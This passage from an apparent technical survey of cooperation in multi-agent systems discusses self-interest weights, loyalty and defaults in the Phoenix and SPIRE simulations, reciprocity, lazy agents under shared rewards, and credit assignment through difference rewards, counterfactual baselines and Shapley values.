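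In mixed traffic, average journey times improved sharply once more than 20% of the cars were benevolent and changed little beyond 50%. Mohamed and Huhns conclude that only about half the agents need to be benevolent. This fits the argument about surplus helpers, since another benevolent car adds little if the cars ahead have already cleared the mattresses.

These results show that a society can benefit from help that its members give only in their spare time. They don't show how much restricting help to spare time contributed, because Mohamed and Huhns did not simulate cars that clear every mattress regardless of their deadlines. Their simulator recorded how many cars arrived late, but they plotted only average journey times, which don't show how often the cars met their own goal of arriving on time.

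### Six fire chiefs

Hogg and Jennings tested weights instead of priorities. They first reported their fire-fighting experiments in 1999 and extended them in *Socially Intelligent Reasoning for Autonomous Agents* (2001). Both papers use Phoenix, a simulation of forest fires in a park. Six fire chiefs each protect one region and start with one, two or three bulldozers. A chief never needs more than three for a single fire. Each run has two to six fires, with random starting times, places, sizes and weather. A chief's utility depends on how much land burns in its region, and the system's utility depends on how much burns in the whole park.

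In Phoenix, when a fire breaks out, a chief can fight it with its own bulldozers or ask another chief to lend one. It estimates how much land an extra bulldozer would save, how likely the other chief is to agree, and how long the request and the journey would take. It also estimates what the lender might lose if a fire broke out in the lender's area while the bulldozer was away, because a request can crowd out a local goal that the lender does not have yet.

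Hogg and Jennings gave the chiefs five pairs of weights, from 1 : 0 for selfish chiefs, who counted only their own land, to 0 : 1 for selfless chiefs, who counted only the others' land. In the first experiments, all six chiefs had the same weights. Balanced chiefs (0.5 : 0.5) lost the least land across the park. Chiefs with a social tendency (0.25 : 0.75) generally did well too, and selfless chiefs did worse than either. The two types that favored their own land did worst, and their results worsened fastest when bulldozers were scarce. With three bulldozers each, the chiefs rarely needed one another, and the differences shrank.

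Balanced chiefs have μ = 1, so this result favours counting oneself equally with others. The only weights tested that favoured the chief's own land while still giving some weight to the others were 0.75 : 0.25 (μ = 1/3), and they did worse than equal weights. Hogg and Jennings tested no values of μ between 1/3 and 1, so we don't know how a small premium, like the 25% in the example of the nine requests, would perform.

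A small calculation shows why μ = 1 has an advantage. Suppose an extra bulldozer would save A 30 hectares. C could lend one, but there is a one-in-five chance that C will have a fire and lose another 100 hectares without the bulldozer, an expected loss of 20. The loan would therefore save the park 10 hectares on average. Leaving aside the time a request takes, A requests the bulldozer if 30 is more than μ × 20, and C lends it if μ × 30 is more than 20, so both conditions hold when μ = 1.

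| Weights (self : others) | μ | Does A ask? | Would C lend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (1 : 0) | 0 | Yes | No |
| Selfish tendency (0.75 : 0.25) | 1/3 | Yes | No |
| Balanced (0.5 : 0.5) | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Social tendency (0.25 : 0.75) | 3 | No | Yes |
| Selfless (0 : 1) | None | No | Yes |

The loan happens only in the balanced society. At μ = 1, chiefs agree on every loan that saves the park land and on no others. At μ = 1/3 and at μ = 3, they agree only if the borrower's gain is more than three times the lender's loss. Missing the loan does more harm in the self-biased societies, where A asks, C refuses, and the fire spreads while A waits for the answer. In the selfless societies, A doesn't ask and starts work at once. Hogg and Jennings give this delay as the reason selfless chiefs did better than self-biased ones.

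Selfless chiefs lose land because they never ask for help, even when a neighbour's bulldozers are standing idle. A loan would benefit only their own region, which they don't count, but that region is part of the park, so their modesty costs the group land. (The chiefs weren't quite consistent about this. Hogg and Jennings define selfless chiefs as never asking, but say in their discussion of the results that they do ask when they have no bulldozers left.)

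Hogg and Jennings were surprised to find that an individual chief with a social tendency did very badly when bulldozers were scarce. They argue that scarcity makes an extra bulldozer so valuable that these chiefs ask for one despite their concern for others, while their neighbours would lose too much by lending one. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the weights, since a chief at μ = 3 should ask less readily and lend more readily than a balanced chief at any level of scarcity. Either the chiefs' estimates differed between societies in a way the papers don't describe, or the finding is partly due to chance.

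Chance could well explain the results, because six agents and 12 runs give little data. If each number of fires from two to six is equally likely, and so is each region, 12 runs contain about 48 fires, or eight per region. The results for individuals follow one sample chief, so they depend on about eight fires in that chief's region. If the land lost varied from run to run with a standard deviation of half its average, an average over 12 runs would have a standard error of 14%. The difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 20%, so a gap of less than 40% between two types of chief could easily be due to chance. Comparing them on identical fires would remove much of this noise. Hogg and Jennings state that averaging over 12 runs gave statistically significant results, but they don't name a test, and they present the land losses only as graphs.

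Theory predicts that the balanced chiefs will come first, because they are the only chiefs whose objective is the quantity the experiment measures. This makes their first place more credible than 12 runs alone would. The order of the other types is less certain. The experiment also provides little evidence about crowding out in large societies. A chief has only five neighbours, and most have no fire at any given moment, so it never has to choose between its own region and a long list of requests.

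### A few selfish chiefs in a selfless society

Hogg and Jennings then mixed the types, making 25%, 50% or 75% of the chiefs selfish and the rest either balanced or selfless. In both mixtures, the unselfish chiefs lost more land as the selfish share grew. The balanced chiefs suffered less because they refuse to lend a bulldozer when they would lose more than the borrower gains. Selfless chiefs grant any request they can, so selfish neighbours can borrow their bulldozers even when a fire at home is likely.

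Adding selfish chiefs to a balanced society worsened the overall result for the park. Adding a few to a selfless society improved the result, but adding more worsened it. Hogg and Jennings attribute the improvement to bulldozers being better distributed. Selfless chiefs are willing to lend bulldozers, but none of them asks to borrow any. When a selfish chief asks, its neighbours agree, and idle bulldozers go to a fire.

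This explanation also accounts for the later decline. A loan requires a selfish chief to ask and a selfless one to lend. Among six chiefs, there are five such pairs when one chief is selfish, nine when three are, and only five again when five are. As their number grows, the selfish chiefs also waste more time asking one another.

The selfish chiefs contributed by making their needs known, but an agent does not have to be selfish to do that. Balanced chiefs also ask, and unlike selfish ones they consider the lender's risk. Selfless chiefs could have had the same benefit from a rule that made them report their fires and let the lender decide. Cesta, Miceli and Rizzo's *Effects of different interaction attitudes on a multi-agent system performance* (1996) makes this option easier to see by classifying agents as solitary, parasite, selfish or social on two separate scales, one for self-sufficiency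 and one for how much help they give. In Phoenix, by contrast, one pair of weights controls both asking and lending, so a chief cannot become more generous without also becoming more reluctant to ask.

The percentages are also hard to interpret, because a quarter of six chiefs is one and a half and three quarters is four and a half. Hogg and Jennings don't explain how they made up these societies. They may have averaged over neighbouring whole numbers, but then it is unclear how many selfish chiefs gave the best result. The experiment shows that some self-interest can help a selfless group, but it doesn't give a reliable figure for how much.

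### Changing the weights and learning whom to ask

Hogg and Jennings concluded from the first experiments that no chief should keep the same strategy in all conditions. In the 2001 paper they added a controller above the chief's ordinary decision procedure. It considers the number of bulldozers available, the weather, how dangerous the fire is and which neighbours have already received a request about it. It then sets the weight the chief gives to others, which neighbours are worth asking, and which neighbours' utilities the chief includes in its calculation. Limiting whose utilities are included saves time, which matters because the fire keeps growing while the chief works out how a loan would affect the others.

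Hogg and Jennings compared chiefs that had this controller with balanced and selfish chiefs, the best and worst of the fixed types. Whether chiefs had one, two or three bulldozers each, those with the controller lost less land, both individually and across the park. In some settings the improvement for an individual chief was almost 50%.

This is weak evidence that agents should favour themselves when resources are short, because the controller changed all three settings together and Hogg and Jennings didn't test them separately. They had suggested in 1999 that a chief under heavy pressure might give its own utility more weight and consider only some of its neighbours. But they attribute much of the gain to faster decisions and better-chosen requests. A chief that kept μ at 1 and considered only the two neighbours most likely to matter might have gained just as much. In the earlier experiments,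 fixed self-biased weights did the most harm when resources were scarce.

The next version kept the weights unchanged and added learning, which was meant to prevent useless requests. Each chief keeps a score for every neighbour and adjusts it after a request according to how much land the request saved. The learning rate determines how much one experience changes the score. The chief usually asks the neighbours with the highest scores, but sometimes tries others in case they have become more helpful. How often it does so depends on a second parameter, the temperature T. In the standard formula, the chance of choosing a neighbour with score Q is proportional to e^(Q/T). If two neighbours have scores of 4 and 2, a chief asks the better one 88% of the time at T = 1 and 62% of the time at T = 4.

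Chiefs that learned in this way lost less land than those with the controller alone, at every level of resources. Faster learning helped most when each chief had only one bulldozer, because waiting for a refusal was most harmful then. More experimenting generally made things worse, although a moderate amount helped slightly. A new neighbour was often farther away, so its bulldozer took longer to arrive.

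Hogg and Jennings also placed the learning chiefs among selfish ones, who never lend. A single learner in a selfish society did much worse than learners in a society of learners. It could learn to stop asking for help, but it still had to fight every fire alone. When half the chiefs were learners, more experimenting first reduced their performance and then improved it slightly, because they had to try a fair number of neighbours before finding the ones who would help.

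Learning whom to ask may bring back crowding out in another form, because if every chief learns which neighbours are most generous, those neighbours will receive most of the requests. In the earlier calculation, a welfare-maximising agent with five requests a day pursues its own goal one day in six. If its reputation for generosity brings in 20 requests a day, this drops to one day in 21. Hogg and Jennings didn't report how the requests were distributed among the chiefs. With only six chiefs and a handful of fires, the effect was probably small, but it would grow with the size of the society.

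An agent could protect its own goals by helping less whenever it falls behind. Frasheri, Cürüklü and Ekström simulated agents that become more willing to help when they have completed more tasks than a fixed threshold, and less willing when they have completed fewer. Willingness to help increased the number of tasks agents completed, but only when the need for help was low.

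## Weighing loyalty to the group against outside work

An agent can also face the opposite conflict, when it has promised its time to a team and is then offered more profitable work elsewhere. Glass and Grosz (2003), in *Socially Conscious Decision-Making*, studied this choice with a simulation called SPIRE. Its agents are self-interested, but the designer can give them some loyalty to the team. Moderately loyal agents earned the most in total. This may be evidence that a team gains when its members keep some self-interest, depending on what SPIRE counts as loyalty.

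### A week in SPIRE

The team's 12 agents look after a cluster of workstations. Each week has 40 time slots with ten tasks in each, such as restoring files or refilling a printer. A task is worth between 5 and 100 to the agent that does it. A scheduler shares out the 400 tasks at the start of the week. In any slot, ten agents have work and two are free.

During the week, randomly chosen agents receive between 250 and 350 outside offers, each of which clashes with a task the agent already has. Offers pay more than tasks on average. The difference is large in the first SPIRE experiments (Sullivan, Glass and colleagues, 1999, *Intention Reconciliation in the Context of Teamwork*), where offers are worth from 100 to 195. To accept an offer, an agent must drop its task, which is called defaulting. If another agent is free, it takes over the task and earns its value; otherwise the task goes undone.

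Every default costs the team money, and all 12 agents share the cost equally. In the 1999 settings, the cost is about 109 if another agent is free to step in, so the defaulter pays about 9 and the other eleven pay about 100 between them. If nobody is free, the cost rises by four times the value of the task.

The team also keeps a record of defaults. An agent's score falls by 1 for a default that someone covers and by 5 for one that nobody covers. Each deduction halves every week. The agent with the best score gets the ten most valuable tasks, the next agent gets the next ten, and so on until everyone has ten. The scheduler assigns the other 280 tasks at random.

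This record gives agents an individual incentive that the team depends on. When Sullivan and colleagues removed it from the scheduler's calculations, agents accepted over 90% of their outside offers and finished with negative incomes, because each agent considered only its own share, one twelfth, of the cost of a default. When the scheduler used the record to assign ten tasks per agent, agents earned slightly more than they would have by doing all their original tasks.

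### How an agent decides

Glass and Grosz added an internal reward, which they call brownie points. An agent starts with a stock of points and updates it after each decision:

points after defaulting = current points − (task value)² / offer value

points after staying = current points + offer value / task value

An agent gains the most points by turning down a lucrative outside offer to keep a minor group task, and loses the most by dropping a valuable group task for an offer that is barely better. Nobody else sees the points, and they don't affect which tasks the agent receives.

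The agent weighs these points against its expected income. If it stays, its current income is the value of the task. If it defaults, its current income is the value of the offer minus its share of the group's cost. To this it adds future income. It estimates F, the value of the tasks its record will earn it next week, and discounts each later week by a further factor of 0.8. If it doesn't know when the team's work will end, this gives

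0.8F + 0.8²F + 0.8³F + … = 4F

Income and points have different units, so the agent divides each income by the larger of its two possible incomes, and does the same with the points. It then chooses the option with the higher value of

U = (1 − w) × income + w × points

where w is the weight on loyalty, between 0 and 1.

Suppose an agent with 100 points has a task worth 50 and receives an offer worth 80. Another agent is free to take over, and the agent expects F to be 900 whatever it does, so its future income is 3,600 either way. Staying gives it 3,650. Defaulting gives it 3,600 + 80 − 9 = 3,671, which is higher by 0.57% of the larger figure. But it would have 100 + 80/50 = 101.6 points after staying and only 100 − 2,500/80 = 68.75 after defaulting, a difference of 32.3%. The two options are equal when

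(1 − w) × 0.0057 = w × 0.323

which gives w = 0.017. Above that weight, the agent keeps its task.

This switching point depends heavily on the agent's circumstances, so the same weight can lead to different choices. With 1,000 points in store, the agent would lose only 3.3% of its points through the same default, and it would accept the offer at any weight up to 0.15. If it expected the default to reduce F by 50, it would lose 200 in future income and refuse the offer even at w = 0.

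### The best weight was about 0.3

Glass and Grosz gave all 12 agents the same weight on loyalty and ran the simulation for 52 weeks, leaving the first ten out of the statistics so that the agents' records had time to diverge. They averaged 30 runs for each setting. As the weight rose, the agents defaulted less, and their income from group tasks, after the costs of defaults, rose steadily. The team's collective welfare, which is its total income including outside offers, peaked at a weight of about 0.3 and then fell, though some neighbouring weights did equally well within the margin of error. Glass and Grosz had expected the peak to be near 1.

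Their explanation is that very loyal agents turned down offers that would have more than repaid the group's loss. The table shows how this can happen. It uses the costs from 1999 and an agent that has 1,000 points and expects a future income of 3,600 whether or not it defaults.

| Task value | Offer value | Is another agent free? | Agent's own gain from defaulting | Change in the team's total | Agent refuses if w is above |
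|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | Yes | 21 | −29 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 195 | No | 53 | −414 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 195 | Yes | 86 | +86 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 100 | Yes | 86 | −9 | 0.54 |

In the top row, the team still earns 50 from the task because a free agent does it. It also earns 80 from outside but pays 109 for the default, so its total falls from 50 to 21. At w = 0.1, the agent accepts all four offers, three of which harm the team. At w = 0.25, it accepts the one that helps and refuses two of the harmful ones. At w = 0.6, it refuses everything and the team loses the chance to gain 86. A moderate weight does best here, but no weight gets all four decisions right. (That 0.25 is close to the measured peak is an accident, since a different stock of points would change the whole last column.)

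The problem is that the formula for brownie points includes only the values of the task and the offer. An agent that drops a task worth 100 for an offer worth 195 loses the same number of points whether or not another agent is free to take over, but the team's total rises by 86 if one is free and falls by 414 if none is.

### What an agent that computed total income would do

Brownie points stand in for welfare by rewarding an agent for keeping its commitments, which is often but not always good for the team. An agent that maximised total income directly would not need them, because it knows the value of the task and the offer, and whether anyone is free. If someone is free, defaulting changes the total by the value of the offer minus 109. If nobody is, five times the value of the task is also subtracted. The agent's loss of future income does not affect the total, because any good tasks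 it loses through a bad record go to its teammates.

Such an agent has μ = 1 and still defaults often. Nine in ten offers are worth more than 109, so it would accept most offers that arrived while another agent was free to replace it.

A rough calculation suggests that accepting offers above 109 until nobody is free would earn more than any weight on loyalty. With two free agents per slot, the team can cover 80 defaults a week. Each default would add about 43 on average, or roughly 3,470 a week. The 400 tasks are worth about 21,000, so total income would be about 16% higher than if nobody defaulted. Glass and Grosz plot their results on a scale that ends at 12%, so even their best weight gained less than this. The comparison assumes that their offers and costs were the same as in 1999.

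The agents could do better still by looking ahead, since accepting a mediocre offer may use up a free agent that another agent will need for a better offer later. If they accepted only offers of at least 150, the gain would be about 22%. Maximising the total directly is therefore harder than it looks, and a rule of thumb like loyalty could be useful to agents that can't predict future offers. But the peak at 0.3 is no reason to set μ below 1. In the fire-fighting experiments, where equal weights did best, the weights applied to the land losses that Hogg and Jennings measured, whereas in SPIRE the weight applies to something else.

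Later experiments fit this reading. Grosz, Kraus and colleagues (2002), in *The Influence of Social Norms and Social Consciousness on Intention Reconciliation*, used 60 agents and reduced the number of offers to 30% of the number of tasks. The best weight on brownie points was only 0.1. They also tried a different penalty, which cut an agent's pay for some tasks according to its own record and the team's. Under this policy, an agent's future income no longer depended on how it ranked against its teammates, so agents could predict that income more accurately, and the best weight was 0. Grosz and colleagues conclude that brownie points can help when agents are very uncertain about future offers and tasks. Several settings differed between these experiments, including how heavily agents discounted the future, so better prediction may not fully explain the results.

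### Fewer tasks, and advice to designers

The peak at a moderate weight depended on how busy the team was. Glass and Grosz repeated the experiment with two and six tasks per slot instead of ten, still assigning about 30% of them by record. In both cases, total income was much the same over a wide range of weights (0.1 to 0.7 with two tasks per slot) and appeared to be highest at 0.

The number of free agents helps to explain why purely self-interested agents did so well. Sullivan and colleagues found that no other agent was free to take over the task in about 40% of offers when there were ten tasks per slot, but in only 0.02% when there were six. When another agent does the task, the team loses only the 109, and most offers are worth more than that. An agent that pursues its own income then usually also does what is best for the team. This doesn't explain why the results were so flat above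 0.1.

Glass and Grosz couldn't explain the sudden change in behaviour between weights of 0 and 0.1 either. The conversion of income into proportions may be part of the cause. Future income is so large that a single offer changes the total by a few per cent at most, whereas an agent that defaults can lose a third of its points. Even a small weight on the points can therefore determine whether the agent defaults.

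Glass and Grosz advise against w = 0 despite its high total income, because agents without brownie points default most and earn least from group tasks. They recommend agents that occasionally drop a commitment for outside work. Total income varies little across a wide range of weights above 0, so they suggest that a designer choose the weight by how many defaults are acceptable. This is sensible if a default harms somebody outside the team, such as a user whose files nobody restores. But in that case total income is an incomplete measure of welfare, and the designer could add the user's loss to the cost of a default.

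They also advise designers not to tell agents when the team's work will end. Agents that knew it would end after 52 weeks began to default more often about ten weeks before the end. By the last week, a bad record could no longer hurt them, so they were defaulting nearly three times as often as agents that didn't know the end date.

### Charging agents for defaults

*Learning and Decision-Making for Intention Reconciliation* (Das, Grosz and Pfeffer, 2002) uses a simpler version of SPIRE, in which a fixed cutoff replaces loyalty. An agent defaults on a group task whenever the value of an outside offer exceeds that of the task by more than the cutoff. Das and colleagues proved that, in their model, an agent that looks one step ahead to the effect on its reputation follows exactly this rule. Each default lowers the whole group's reputation, which reduces everyone's pay for later tasks.

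When all agents had the same cutoff, average income was highest at an intermediate value. The cutoff is in the same units as income, so this result is easier to interpret than the peak at 0.3. Das and colleagues infer that the group loses about 2 from each default, when the average task is worth about 1. An agent with a cutoff of 2 therefore defaults only if it gains more than the group loses. With a lower cutoff it accepts offers that reduce total income, and with a higher one it refuses offers that would increase it. An intermediate amount of loyalty is best only because a default does the group some harm, but a limited amount.

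They propose charging agents a fee of 2 for each default and eliminating individual reputations. Self-interested agents would then act roughly as the group would want, and nobody could profit by being less loyal than the rest. But somebody has to estimate the fee, and it may become wrong if the environment changes.

Without such a fee, less loyal agents do profit. When Das and colleagues mixed agents with cutoffs of 1 and 4.5, the less loyal agents earned more in every mixture, although both types earned more when a larger share of the group was loyal. *Intention Reconciliation by Collaborative Agents* (Sullivan, Grosz and Kraus, 2000) reports the same pattern in an earlier version of SPIRE with brownie points, but the advantage was small and disappeared when offers were scarce. With offers equal to 10% of the tasks and eleven-twelfths of the agents using brownie points, those agents had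 a normalised income of 0.950, against 0.935 for the rest.

Agents that learned their own cutoffs also defaulted too much. Ten agents learning together defaulted on at least 87% of opportunities and earned an average of 1.98, while two agents learning together defaulted on 69% and earned 2.14. Das and colleagues attribute this to noisy estimates, which are worse in a larger group. Agents would have an incentive to default too much even with perfect estimates, because each agent learns from its own losses, and in a group of ten most of the damage to the group's reputation falls on others. In a group where nine agents had a fixed cutoff of 2, the tenth earned most with a cutoff of 1.

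### Helping those who have helped before

Reciprocity is another way to give cooperative behaviour an individual incentive. In Sen (1996), in *Reciprocity*, self-interested agents help one another according to a running account of past favours. Agent k's balance with agent i, written B, is everything k has saved through i's help minus everything k has spent on helping i. When i asks for help that would cost k an amount C, k agrees with probability

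1 / (1 + e^((C − βA − B)/τ))

where A is the average cost of k's own tasks. The constant β sets how generous k is to strangers, and τ sets how sharply its willingness changes with the cost and the balance.

Sen used β = 0.5 and τ = 0.75. Suppose A = 4 and the favour would cost 2. If the two agents have no history, k helps half the time. If i's past help has left k with a balance of 2, the probability rises to 94%, and with a balance of −2 it falls to 6%. Occasional help to strangers lets cooperation begin, and the balance stops an agent from giving indefinitely to one that never gives back. Brownie points, by contrast, reward an agent for staying loyal whatever its teammates do.

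Sen tested the rule with up to 100 agents that deliver packages from a depot along four routes. An agent can ask another going the same way to take its package, but only if this would cost the helper less than it saves the agent that asks. Agents that always helped reduced their average costs by about a third compared with agents that worked alone. Reciprocal agents did slightly worse than those that always helped, because they sometimes refused worthwhile requests from agents that already owed them a lot.

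The always-helping agents did best because every request in this simulation benefits the group. Sen acknowledges that the results depend on this assumption. When all agents aim to benefit the group, reciprocity can only reduce welfare. It is useful when some agents are selfish, asking for help but never giving it. With 25 selfish agents among 100, the selfish agents did better than the reciprocal ones over a small number of deliveries, since they could collect a few favours from each reciprocal agent before it stopped helping. Over a larger number, the reciprocal agents did better because they kept helping one another.

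Sen also compared his rule with tit-for-tat, in which an agent helps whoever helped it last time. Tit-for-tat agents had average costs less than 5% lower, but they shared the work much less evenly. They ignore the size of a favour, so an agent that once received five minutes' help might have to repay it with hours of work.

The right amount of initial generosity depends on who else is in the group. In *Believing others* (Sen, 2002), reciprocal agents with β = 0.5 outperformed selfish ones until about 80% of the group was selfish. At β = 2, selfish agents did better in every mixture. But when only a tenth of the group was selfish, both types did better at β = 2 than at β = 0.5, because the reciprocal agents formed partnerships more readily.

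Sen found that agents could be this generous without losing out if they told each other their balances. An agent then considers everyone's balance with the agent asking for help, so a selfish agent can no longer exploit each member of the group in turn. Selfish agents can respond by lying about who has helped them, so Sen's more careful agents believe only those with whom they have a positive balance.

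## Learning from one shared reward and crediting each agent's contribution

Most of the agents discussed so far knew or could estimate how much each option was worth to the group. An agent that learns from a shared reward has to find this out by trial and error, even though the reward also depends on its teammates' actions.

### How noise grows with the group

Suppose that n agents each produce a result that varies by chance with variance σ², independently of the others' results. The shared reward is the sum of these results, so its variance is

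σ² + σ² + … + σ² = nσ²

Agent i has two actions, and the better one raises its own result by d without affecting anybody else's. The shared reward therefore rises by d too, but its variance is n times that of agent i's own result, which makes the effect harder for the agent to detect.

If agent i tries each action m times and compares the averages, the variance of the difference is 2σ²/m when it sees its own result and 2nσ²/m when it sees only the total. With only the total, the agent needs n times as many trials to be equally accurate.

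Suppose n = 10, σ = 1 and d = 0.5, and the difference d must be at least two standard errors for the agent to detect it. The agent needs 32 trials of each action if it learns from its own result, which gives a standard error of √(2/32) = 0.25, and 320 if it learns from the shared reward. Dividing the total by ten doesn't help, because that shrinks the effect of the agent's action by the same factor as the noise.

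All ten agents can learn from the same rounds if they vary their actions independently, so the group doesn't need ten times 320 rounds. But each agent's experiments add noise for the others, and old observations become misleading as teammates change their behaviour. The noise is also worse if the agents' results rise and fall together, as farm incomes do with the weather. With perfect correlation, the variance of the total is n²σ², or 100σ² for ten agents.

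A cleverer analysis of the shared reward can't always avoid this cost. Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, considered n agents that each have one right action, worth 1, and one wrong action, worth 0. The learner sees only the total, which can take n + 1 values, so m rounds can produce at most (n + 1)^m different records. With too few possible records, the learner can't tell apart enough of the 2^n possible patterns of right actions. Bagnell and Ng show that, in the worst case, a learner that is to come within 5% of the best result needs at least

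(0.32n − 1.39) / ln(n + 1)

rounds. For 100,000 traffic lights, with one round a day, that is about 2,780 days. If each light saw its own reward, one day would be enough, because a reward of 0 would show that the other action was right. Bagnell and Ng also prove a more general result for agents that directly affect only a few neighbours. Given enough exploration, the number of rounds they need grows only with the logarithm of n if the learner can use local rewards. For ten agents the lower bound is less than one round, so it is a warning about very large groups and says nothing about small teams.

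### Lazy agents

Besides slowing learning with noise, a shared reward can keep one agent from learning at all. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) called this the lazy agent problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. When one of two agents learns something useful first, the other's clumsy experiments get in its way and lower the team's reward, so the second agent learns to do nothing. The paper borrows an example from Hausknecht's 2016 thesis, in which the weaker of two footballers learns to avoid shooting because its shots are usually worse than its teammate's.

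In Fetch, a maze task, two agents collect items from the far side of a map and bring them back. The team earns 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery. In one version, both agents must use a single narrow corridor. Suppose the first agent can fetch one item a minute alone, earning the team 8 points a minute. If the second agent wanders into the corridor and blocks half the trips, the team earns 4. If the agents learned to take turns, the team might earn 16. To learn this, the second agent would have to go through a stage in which the team earns less than it would if that agent stood still.

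This isn't free-riding in the usual sense. An agent with a shared reward gains as much from useful work as its teammates do, and saves nothing by being idle. Sunehag and colleagues found laziness even when a single learner controlled both agents, so neither could have been exploiting the other. An idle agent does, however, receive a reward whenever its teammate scores, and over a short period this can make idleness look productive. (Researchers have since described lazy agents in teams of language models too.)

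Sunehag and colleagues addressed this with a neural network that learns to split the team's value between the agents. It predicts the team's future reward as the sum of two numbers, each calculated only from what one agent has seen and done. Training adjusts the network until the sum fits the rewards the team receives. Each agent then picks the action that makes its own number highest. In Fetch, an agent's number rose shortly before that agent made a delivery, although the reward did not identify which agent had earned it. Across seven tasks, with ten runs of each design, teams that split the value this way did much better than independent learners or a single learner choosing both agents' actions.

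Splitting the value did not eliminate laziness by itself. In Fetch with one corridor, laziness persisted until both agents used the same network weights, which let each agent use what the other had learned. Shared weights caused problems in the Checkers task, where one agent receives ten times as much reward per apple as the other.

### Paying for the difference an agent makes

A more direct remedy calculates what each agent added. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, pay agent i the group's result minus what the result would have been without i's action:

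D_i = W(everyone's actions) − W(the same actions, but with i's replaced by a fixed default)

They called this the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film, but it is now usually called a difference reward. The default action is often to do nothing.

The second term doesn't depend on agent i's action. If i switches actions while the others keep theirs, D_i and W change by the same amount. Any action that improves an agent's difference reward therefore improves the group's result too.

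Subtracting the second term also removes noise. In the example with ten agents, the other nine agents' results appear in both terms and cancel, which leaves only agent i's own result. The variance falls from 10σ² to σ², and the number of trials needed for each action falls from 320 to 32. The noise cancels only if the other nine agents' random results are the same in both terms. If the designer reran the simulation without agent i and the other nine got new random results, the difference would have a variance of 10σ² + 9σ² = 19σ², almost twice that of the shared reward.

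A difference reward differs from an agent's own result when agents affect one another. Suppose agents A, B and C can each work in field X or field Y. Field X yields 12 with one worker, 18 with two and 21 with three. Field Y yields 6 with one worker and 9 with two. The table compares C's difference reward with an equal share of the yield from the field where it works.

| Who works where | W | W without C | C's difference reward | C's equal share |
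|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three in X | 21 | 18 | 3 | 7 |
| A and B in X, C in Y | 24 | 18 | 6 | 6 |

If C moves from X to Y, the total rises by 3 and so does C's difference reward. C's equal share falls from 7 to 6, so an agent rewarded by equal shares would stay in the crowded field. Suppose A loses a cow worth 10 on the day C first tries field Y. The shared reward falls from 21 to 14, and C may conclude that Y was a mistake. C's difference reward still rises from 3 to 6, because the loss lowers both of its terms equally and cancels out.

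Wolpert and colleagues tested the same three kinds of reward on a larger problem. Each week, 168 agents choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x visitors is worth x × e^(−x/6) to the group. This value is highest at six visitors, so the bar has good places for only 42 agents a week. In one version all seven nights count, and in another only one does.

Agents that learned from the group's total eventually reached the best result in both versions. When one night counted, they took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as agents with difference rewards. When all seven counted, they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. Agents that received an equal share of their night's value did badly from the start and got worse over time.

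In a typical week of the seven-night version, the agents with difference rewards put six visitors on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. The total is close to the highest possible, but an equal share of the crowded night's value is almost nothing. If one of the 132 moved to a quiet night, its equal share there would be 0.31. But a seventh visitor would lower that night's value from 2.21 to 2.18, so the agent's difference reward would be −0.03, and it stays on the crowded night. Difference rewards thus make each agent attend to its effect on the group, even when another choice would give it a larger share.

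### Which default, and who calculates it

In the bar, a difference reward is easy to calculate because an agent needs only the attendance on the night it chose. In most simulations, calculating it requires working out what would have happened without the agent. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that this takes a separate simulation for each agent, so a team of ten needs ten extra runs for every real one. The designer also has to choose a default action, and there is often no obvious one, since doing nothing is not a sensible default for a racing car, for example.

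Every fixed default preserves the direction of improvement, but some remove more noise than others. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes the "aristocrat" utility, which subtracts the average result over the agent's possible actions. It gives a clearer signal than a fixed default but takes more work to evaluate. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, agents that all affect the same part of a system get essentially the same difference reward, as if they were a small team sharing one reward. This removes noise from the rest of the system but leaves the noise within the team.

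Foerster and colleagues replaced the extra simulations with a prediction. During training, a neural network called a critic learns to estimate the group's future reward, Q, from the state of the world and everyone's actions. An agent's signal is then

A_i = Q(actual actions) − Σ_b π_i(b) × Q(b, the others' actual actions)

where π_i(b) is the probability that agent i would choose action b. The sum is the counterfactual baseline, the result to expect if the others did what they actually did and agent i acted as it usually does.

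In the two-field example, suppose A and B are in X, and C currently chooses X three-quarters of the time. The baseline is 0.75 × 21 + 0.25 × 24 = 21.75. If C chooses X, its signal is 21 − 21.75 = −0.75, and if it chooses Y, the signal is +2.25. C therefore learns to choose Y more often. The baseline is the same whichever field C picks, so subtracting it doesn't bias what the agent learns, as *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) explains.

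The calculation requires little computation because the critic takes the other agents' actions as input and returns a value for each of agent i's actions in a single pass. With ten agents and five actions each, it returns five numbers per agent, while a network with a separate output for every combination of actions would need almost ten million outputs. After training, the agents no longer need the critic, and each acts on its own observations.

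In StarCraft battles where each agent controlled one unit with a narrow field of view, Foerster and colleagues' method did better than other methods that train agents with a critic. But it makes the agents depend on the critic's accuracy. Both terms of the formula are estimates, and errors that differ between an agent's actions can push it toward worse ones. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) adds that the baseline's accuracy in measuring an agent's contribution depends on the agent having tried every action often enough in each state. This is hard when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel.

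### Shapley credit

Difference rewards don't add up to the group's result. When A and B work in field X and C works in field Y, the total is 24, but each agent's difference reward is 6, which makes 18. The missing 6 comes from A and B's overlapping work. Field X would still yield 12 if either A or B left, but nothing if both left.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the whole result. It adds the agents one at a time, records how much each raises the total when it joins, and averages this over every possible order:

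φ_i = average over all orders of [v(those before i, and i) − v(those before i)]

Here v is the result that a set of agents achieves without the rest. A adds 12 if it joins before B and 6 if it joins after, so its Shapley value is 9, and B's is the same. C adds 6 in any order, so the three values sum to 24, the result all three achieve together. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) lists three properties that make the method attractive: the values sum to the whole team's result, an agent that never adds anything gets nothing, and agents with equal contributions get equal credit.

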